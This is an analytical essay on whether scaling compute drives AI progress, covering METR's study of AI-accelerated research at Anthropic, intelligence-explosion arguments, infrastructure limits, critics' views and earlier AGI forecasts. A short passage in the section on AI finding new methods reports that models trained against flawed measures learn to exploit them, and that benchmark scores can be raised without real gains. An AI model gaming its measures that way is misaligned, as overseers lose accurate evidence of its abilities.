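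Since effective compute is a product, each factor's share of the growth depends on the logarithm of how much that factor grew. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and methods account for log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of the growth.

Researchers estimate the multiplier in two ways. One is to use results from many published models to work out how much less compute each later year's models needed to reach the same loss. This captures everything that changed, including better data, but doesn't show which changes mattered. The other is to train models with and without a single improvement, which isolates its effect but is affordable mainly for small models.

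Two ways of measuring the gains from better methods have given very different answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that ten years of better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000, or about 2.7 times a year. In the paper's own experiments on very small models, the main innovations gave a total gain of only about 7.9 times. Those models were comparable to ones trained with 10¹⁵ operations, about 300 million times fewer than GPT-3 used.

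Most of this gap closes if some methods save more compute as models grow. The main example is the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute increases, so its advantage starts small and grows with model size. At 2023 compute levels, the paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times. Improvements that help equally at every size account for a factor of 2.6, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data accounts for 3.7. That leaves a factor of about 350 for the Transformer, or 72% of the total on the logarithmic measure.

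*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most powerful improvements tended to depend on compute. All the compute-dependent improvements in the study changed attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens. According to the paper, this pattern may only reflect which improvements were selected.

These findings partly support Amodei's hypothesis. Two changes account for nearly 90% of the measured gain, so most clever techniques mattered little. But one of the two was the Transformer, a new idea that saved more compute than all the others combined. The estimate also stops at 2023, before developers made heavy use of RL and long reasoning.

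### Why the shares are uncertain

The Transformer's 350-fold gain depended on compute as much as on the idea, since a laboratory limited to tiny models would have seen little of it. Experiments also make it hard to separate compute from algorithmic progress. A company that triples its processors can train a larger model and test more ideas, and the resulting discoveries count as algorithmic progress even though the extra processors made them possible.

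*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods supply perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data. The upper figure looks too high, because if training compute grows fourfold a year, an 80% share means that methods improve 256-fold a year, compared with eightfold for a 60% share. The essay may, however, be using a broader measure of progress than effective compute. Separate estimates for data are harder to find, because better data also lowers the compute needed for a given ability and so usually counts as a better method.

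Reasoning models made it harder to tell how much of the progress came from compute. Epoch AI found that their performance jumped once, then improved two to three times faster than that of other models. But developers started using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and long written reasoning within a few months, so the change in trend can't show which of them caused it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

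The most detailed evidence about what drives progress now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

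The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models. Its main measurement compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

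The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that the earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would not be real, because a low starting point makes later growth look faster.

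After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the team members who made it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Earlier in 2026, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether an unusually large and unsustainable rise in training compute explained the recent jump. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

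One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

A twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a twofold gain in overall progress. If methods normally supply a share s of progress and everything else continues at its old pace, methods must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double overall progress. That is 3 times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra reaches the same range and widens it to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

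Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling the pace by adding only labour takes 4 to 9 times as much of it. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

The result is close to the staff's figure, but both numbers are unreliable. The polls consisted of emoji reactions on Slack, and Cotra's calculation depends heavily on assuming equal weights for labour and experimental compute. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and experimental compute 0.3, a 2.5-fold acceleration would require only 3.7 times as much labour.

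#### The redactions and the reaction

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The published benchmark results alone are consistent with almost no acceleration, so confidence in the twofold figure depends largely on trusting METR's account of what it saw.

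The result surprised many forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz found the surprise odd, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published six weeks before.

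Forecasters in 2025 also thought a larger acceleration was unlikely. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave 8%.

### What the study implies about runaway progress

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought treats the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He treats it as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

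An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop that gets stronger even when compute stays fixed. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort, and the effort must produce better models. Davidson thinks the study shows that better models add much more research labour than he had expected, because about two years of ordinary progress on the index brought a very large increase in labour. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much research effort improves models, since some of the acceleration may have come from AI research becoming easier.

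The middle link is the doubtful one, because extra labour helps less and less if researchers have to queue for the processors that run their experiments. In the version he first published on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the study ruled out strong forms of this worry that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he revised this to say only that it counted against the most extreme form. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. If many good methods appear only at new scales, AI researchers with a fixed supply of processors would also run short of discoveries.

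His caution is justified because Anthropic's training compute kept growing, even though its growth didn't speed up, so the study can't show how well the loop would work without that growth. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked.

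### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress, which the company can meet by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant, how much acceleration they would bring, or when. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible, but the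 filing is mainly a forecast and adds little evidence about what caused past progress.

The earlier dispute over the same threshold shows that the exact number means little. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, but no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

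### Does AI labour support the scaling hypothesis?

If METR is right, progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Most of the extra progress must then have come from better research, which counts against the idea that compute explains nearly all progress.

A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that scale made AI models useful for research. Anthropic's models became useful this way through more pre-training and RL, and running them takes compute that isn't counted in the training figures. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes laboratories moving compute from serving users to research.

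This answer works for the sufficiency claim, which predicts that scaling will make models good at research. It works less well for Amodei's stronger statement that clever techniques matter little. If better methods account for the acceleration, clever techniques mattered, whether people or models devised them. The most direct test would be to hold a laboratory's compute constant for a year or two while its AI researchers kept working, but no leading company is likely to agree to that.

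### Can the industry keep building?

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he thought the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that year and roughly triple the amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Planned spending is growing much more slowly than the construction in Amodei's sketch. Dylan Patel puts the industry's capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. The sketch implies nine times as much construction in 2028 as in 2026, so if spending only doubled, each gigawatt would have to cost less than a quarter as much. If $1 trillion buys 15 gigawatts, the 300 gigawatts implied for 2029 would cost $20 trillion. The true price is lower, because some of the 2026 spending pays for sites that will open later. But even at half that price, construction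 in 2029 would cost $10 trillion, close to the forecast in the podcast's introduction for the industry's total spending by the end of the decade.

Electricity is an even clearer obstacle. In its latest World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts across all data centers, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Running 300 gigawatts continuously would take more than 2,600 terawatt-hours a year.

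The agency's projection could be too low if governments make it easier to build. For now, the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centers than the local grids can support, and some will never open.

A shortage of chips can limit compute even where electricity is plentiful. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

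Financing is less of a problem, at least while customers keep paying. Compute typically costs a laboratory $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, according to Dylan Patel, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then reached an annual pace of eightfold early in 2026. However, buying compute in a hurry reduces that margin. The short-term contracts behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss cost about $5 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

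Companies are borrowing much of the money to build data centers, so construction could slow or suddenly stop if lenders lost confidence, even while demand for AI kept rising. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

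Compute grows faster than power capacity because newer chips do more operations with the same electricity. If capacity doubles and the chips become 1.4 times as efficient, compute grows 2.8-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by taking a larger share of the total. They are getting about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026, so their share could at most triple. They can therefore expand faster than the industry for a few years, but not indefinitely.

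### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Suppose again that training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows a thousandfold in 2.8 years. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the same increase takes 4.6 years. If methods also slow to 1.7-fold, because laboratories can't test as many ideas at new scales, it takes 7.4 years. In that last case, a forecast that extended the original trend would be more than four years too early, even if the scaling laws held.

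This problem should have little effect on forecasts for 2027, since companies have already ordered or begun building many of the data centers they depend on. It matters more for forecasts for 2035. *METR Time Horizons* describes an argument, made by some people inside the laboratories, that AGI will either arrive during the current expansion or take much longer, because continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Accepting this argument means putting more of the probability of AGI on the next few years, and lowering the yearly chance if the expansion ends without it.

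Companies might also slow down deliberately. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If they did, forecasts based on chips and electricity would be too early even if construction continued.

AI systems that do research could offset slower compute growth by finding better methods faster than people can. In the example above, if compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, methods would have to improve eightfold a year to keep effective compute on its original path. The part of Davidson's feedback loop that METR's study leaves most uncertain is whether AI could improve methods that fast with so little new compute for experiments.

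## Is there something that scale cannot supply?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, mainly academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't define "current approaches", so people who expected the same future could give opposite answers depending on whether they counted reinforcement learning as a current approach.

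A survey also can't show what is missing. Critics have mostly pointed to learning from few examples, learning on the job, and judgment in work that nobody can check quickly. By December 2026, models had overcome many of the specific failures critics once cited, but they still learned much less efficiently than people.

### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, which is more than 200,000 times as many words.

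Ilya Sutskever, who had once told Amodei that the models "just want to learn", thinks they generalise far worse than people. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

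Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and the second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, which would explain why they do well on tests but make basic mistakes in real work.

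Sutton has a different objection to language models. He told Patel in 2025 that they learn to imitate what people say rather than to predict what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no real goal, so there is no standard for whether an action was right, and they don't learn from its consequences while in use. Patel put a version of this to Amodei in the February 2026 interview, though he wasn't sure Sutton would agree with the wording. Patel said that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel.

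Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter. A model starts as random numbers, whereas a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution gave it. Pre-training and RL therefore do some of the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning, so comparing them with childhood alone is unfair. He also said that practice environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, as web text did for GPT-2, rather than to cover every skill.

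This reply explains only part of the gap. Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each, that is about 750 megabytes, far less than the text a model trains on. As Sutskever noted in his interview, evolution also had no time to prepare people for algebra or programming. An evolved head start may explain why children learn to see and walk so well, but people also learn recent inventions quickly, which suggests that they have a better way of learning than models do.

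Amodei is more convincing when he says that the inefficiency may not matter. A laboratory pays for training once and can then run millions of copies of the model. Where examples are plentiful, or a computer can generate and check new ones, an inefficient model can train on more of them. The inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce, as in a new area of science or a job that only one person does.

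Events in 2026 partly support Sutskever. If METR is right about Anthropic, most of the company's acceleration came from better research rather than faster growth in compute. But that research improved the existing approach and brought larger gains than he seemed to expect.

One pessimistic estimate about RL now looks wrong or irrelevant. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that total RL compute might have to grow a millionfold to bring a gain comparable to one GPT generation. No laboratory could have increased its RL compute that much in a year, yet models improved greatly in 2026. Either RL was more productive than Ord calculated, or better pre-training and methods made up for the shortfall.

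SSI hasn't given up on compute either, and Sutskever's disagreement with Amodei is about what to scale. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company gained access to Nvidia's new computing platform in July.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring new skills after training, as an employee does at work. Patel argued in December 2025 that without it, models could not automate even one whole job.

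Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job includes hundreds of small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Building a separate training program for each would cost more than it saved. People are valuable, he argued, because they can do such tasks once someone explains them or they work them out themselves.

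Patel also pointed out that the laboratories were paying for practice environments that taught AI models to browse the web and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this was a waste of money if the models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the work to the building of expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to help program their knowledge into computers. Now companies spend billions of dollars on specialists who write questions and example answers, which Millidge took as a sign that the models lacked "the critical core of learning".

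The dilemma is less strict than Patel made it sound. Even a fast learner benefits from training, and teaching a model Excel once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but objected that most jobs also depend on company-specific knowledge, which nobody can build in beforehand.

#### Is a long input enough?

Amodei argued in February 2026 that models might not need to learn as employees do. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code as part of its input and start work. He said that customers of Claude Code rarely complained that it lacked experience at their company. Even if reading the code this way fell short, he expected to get most of the way to the country of geniuses without continual learning.

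Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a programmer needs to know. Nobody writes down most of what his video editors learn in their first months. He had tried using models for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They did a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't teach them to do better the way he could teach an employee.

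Amodei pointed out that a million tokens of input is equivalent to days or weeks of reading. Six months of work, or 125 working days, comes to 30 million tokens at Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens of thought per working day. Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on long inputs and find enough memory to store the model's record of what it has read. Long inputs are still expensive, because the same chips produce far fewer tokens a second when processing them.

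An employee doesn't remember six months of work word for word, so a model could manage with much less than a full record if it kept good notes. Coding agents already save notes that later sessions can read. Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as which supplier to call, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a macrophage on a badly stained slide. To learn those skills, the model may have to change its parameters as it works, without losing what it already knows.

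#### What has been built since?

Amodei thought there was a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning by early 2028. Patel had predicted that a laboratory would release a feature called continual learning in 2026 and that rivals would soon copy it, but that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years.

Rumours spread in late August that SSI was about to release its first model. The Chinese news article *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) repeated an unverified claim that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, and linked the claim to SSI. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company, which had raised $7 billion, might be close to unveiling a product. No release seems to have followed by early December, so the rumours are very weak evidence.

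In November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems", which are some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". By this test, his 2025 diagnosis still held a year later.

#### Could AI find the missing method?

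In 2025 Patel rejected the argument that laboratories only needed to build an AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn as people do. He found this "super implausible" because the researcher itself would lack a child's ability to learn. By November 2026 he had changed his mind and expected an AI researcher to work this out.

His new argument is that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check. A model could try thousands of new training methods, measuring the loss each achieves on text kept out of training and how quickly the resulting systems master a video game they have never seen. A narrow system could then discover a method that makes its successors more general. Human researchers have also found general methods while working on narrow tasks. They invented the Transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics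 and simple programming.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work. A model trained against a flawed measure learns to exploit the measure's flaws. Patel answers that real improvements in intelligence show up on many measures at once. Testing on many measures makes cheating harder, but they still have to cover the ability in question. Loss on held-out text is probably a poor guide to whether a system could become a good editor after six months on the job. Speed at learning unfamiliar games is a closer measure, though games, unlike jobs, usually show the score immediately.

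If Patel is right, scaling might still lead indirectly to an ability it cannot supply directly, by producing an AI researcher that finds the missing idea. The claim that scaling is sufficient would then be false as stated, because a fundamentally new idea would have been needed, but forecasts based on that claim could still come true.

### Tasks that nobody can check quickly

Amodei's remaining doubt is about work with no quick and reliable test. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model needs a score for each of a very large number of attempts, and his examples are hard to score for different reasons. A mission to Mars takes years and can't be repeated thousands of times. The value of a discovery like CRISPR may not be clear until decades later. Readers can finish a novel in a few days but may disagree about whether it is good.

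Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on checking suggested he doubted that models would generalise, since people become good both at tasks that can be checked and at tasks that can't. Amodei replied that he was almost sure skills would carry over from checkable tasks, and that the risk was that they would do so only partly.

#### The case of mathematics

Mathematics has both kinds of task. A computer can check a proof, but no program can tell whether a new definition will be important. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel discussed this difference with Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, using the history of group theory, the study of symmetry, as an example.

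For centuries, mathematicians looked for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree, like the quadratic formula taught in school. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the problem was connected to symmetry, in particular to how an expression changes when its variables swap places. He didn't solve it, so he had no result to prove that he had asked the right question. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois, still a teenager, went further with ideas that grew into group theory. The experts of the time rejected his papers, which were also incomplete and hard to follow, and it took about a century for the value of his ideas to become clear.

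When no automatic check exists, developers can train a model on expert ratings, but a model trained on the ratings of Galois's reviewers would have learned to avoid work like his. Amodei's hypothesis depends on good judgment carrying over from other areas, and the experts whose ratings could confirm that it does may be wrong.

Sanderson also suggested what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might reveal about AI. If the proof joined two existing fields, it would suit a model's very broad knowledge and have little to do with office work. If it required a whole new theory, he would be surprised if that kind of intelligence had no effect on the rest of the economy. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Patel made his remark about his video editor the same month, so AI's skill at proofs had not yet made it a competent employee.

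#### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly in a report published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, METR included open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

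The first result is striking because models are good at the programming such an evaluation requires. They evidently had more trouble deciding what was worth measuring. But a result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff would find a colleague's proposal useful. A pass-or-fail judgment can also hide progress, since a nearly useful design counts the same as nonsense.

The second task was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) or something like it, because METR (2026) had used that test on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Epoch AI, Redwood Research built LMCA from 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. The subjects include philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated the quality of every argument, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs, where 1 means perfect agreement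 and 0 means no relationship.

This design can test judgment even where nobody knows the right conclusion, because an argument can be bad whichever side is correct. But it can't measure judgment precisely. The experts made 2,140 ratings, about one and a half per argument, so many scores depend on one person's opinion. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, even someone who perfectly predicted the average expert rating would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single expert's ratings. A model's score therefore means little until one compares it with a person's, as METR did.

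Anthropic also says that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. It helped develop LMCA and two other tests of such tasks because much AI safety work depends on reasoning that cannot be checked in these ways. But once developers have a score, they can train models to raise it. As Patel told Sanderson, there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment. Scores on LMCA could therefore rise quickly without a matching improvement in judgment elsewhere.

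METR's results count against any claim that skills have already carried over fully. They don't show whether judgment has stopped improving or is only lagging, because that would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks. The evidence on trends is mixed. METR found earlier that scores on messier tasks rose about as fast as scores on tidy ones. But Naam reports that, between June and October 2026, the horizon in OpenAI's data on its internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's graph predicted. If that continues through 2027, Amodei's partial success will look more likely. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

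### LeCun, Marcus and Chollet

Three well-known critics have made predictions specific enough to check. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions.

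LeCun bases part of his case on how much data a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about a byte a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, which is more than the text used to train a typical large language model a few years ago. By this estimate, children's advantage comes from a richer source of data rather than from more efficient learning. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth still learn to reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

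In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. He also argued that small errors must add up until a long answer goes wrong. Reasoning models have overcome this problem by correcting their own mistakes.

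LeCun's view of physical skill seems to have held up better. In January 2026, METR reported a time horizon of two minutes for making coffee. But that figure is for an old model, and models have quickly improved at using computers, which also depends on sight. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, which tests computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, and anyone who took the title as a forecast has been wrong. Two months later he offered Elon Musk a bet that, by 2029, AI would not be able to do at least three of these five things:

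- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

AI has come closest to meeting the last condition. It also writes programs far longer than 10,000 lines, although people and AI both rarely write that much code without a bug. Models are good at answering questions about novels and films too, but whether they do so "reliably" is open to dispute. Only the cooking condition is clearly out of reach today. Marcus could therefore lose by 2029 even if he is right about robots. He could also claim some credit, since the programs that check proofs are symbolic systems.

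François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so being good at a task proves little if the system has practised it enough. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. Chollet said that larger language models alone would not solve it, and he was right about those trained mainly by pre-training, such as GPT-4o, which scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more compute. Chollet acknowledged this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. Whether it refuted him depends on whether reinforcement learning and long reasoning count as scaling. Amodei's definition of scaling includes at least reinforcement learning.

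Chollet's underlying objection still holds. The third version of his test gives the solver unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns them. Patel said in November 2026 that people still master new video games much faster than AI does, and called this one of the main differences between people and AI.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two forecasts by the researcher Ege Erdil for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Robots that could do these chores would weaken LeCun's case. The game-playing AI would count against Chollet only if it learned each game about as quickly as a person does. An AI that needed thousands of hours of practice per game would still be the kind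 of learner he describes.

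## How confident were forecasters before 2023?

Most of the best-known forecasts from before 2023 gave human-level or transformative AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and the early 2060s. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, chose a much earlier date, 2028. Few forecasters separately estimated how likely scaling was to work at all. Branwen, who argued hardest for it, gave no probability for any year.

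### Estimates by individuals

In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. He later told TIME that he had first made the prediction much earlier. In 2023, he told Patel that he had expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades. He therefore based his prediction on something close to the scaling hypothesis.

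Legg was less consistent about his confidence than about his central date. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its peak was 2025. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, it reaches a cumulative probability of 90% around 2036. That is fourteen years before the 90% date he gave the interviewer, so the curve implies far more confidence than his interview answer.

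Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He relied mainly on long conversations with three researchers, including Amodei, about recent progress and the remaining technical obstacles. He described the three as close friends and warned that they were not a representative sample.

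Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. In 2015 he gave it a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. These figures imply that if AGI had not arrived by 2045, it would have a 44% chance of arriving in the next five years, a sudden rise that is hard to explain. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, but kept the 90% date at 2070. He told readers not to expect an argument for the particular years.

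OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that half the lab bet it was likely within 15 years. That figure is the share of staff who thought AGI likely by then, not the average probability they gave it. If half of them had put the probability at 60% and the other half at 10%, the average would have been 35%. Staff treated the vote mostly as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely.

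### What researchers said in surveys

The best survey available to Karnofsky in 2016 was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of highly cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky put little weight on the survey because he thought people had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates might have been too early if those who replied were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they ignored how quickly money and people were entering the field.

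Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. The respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

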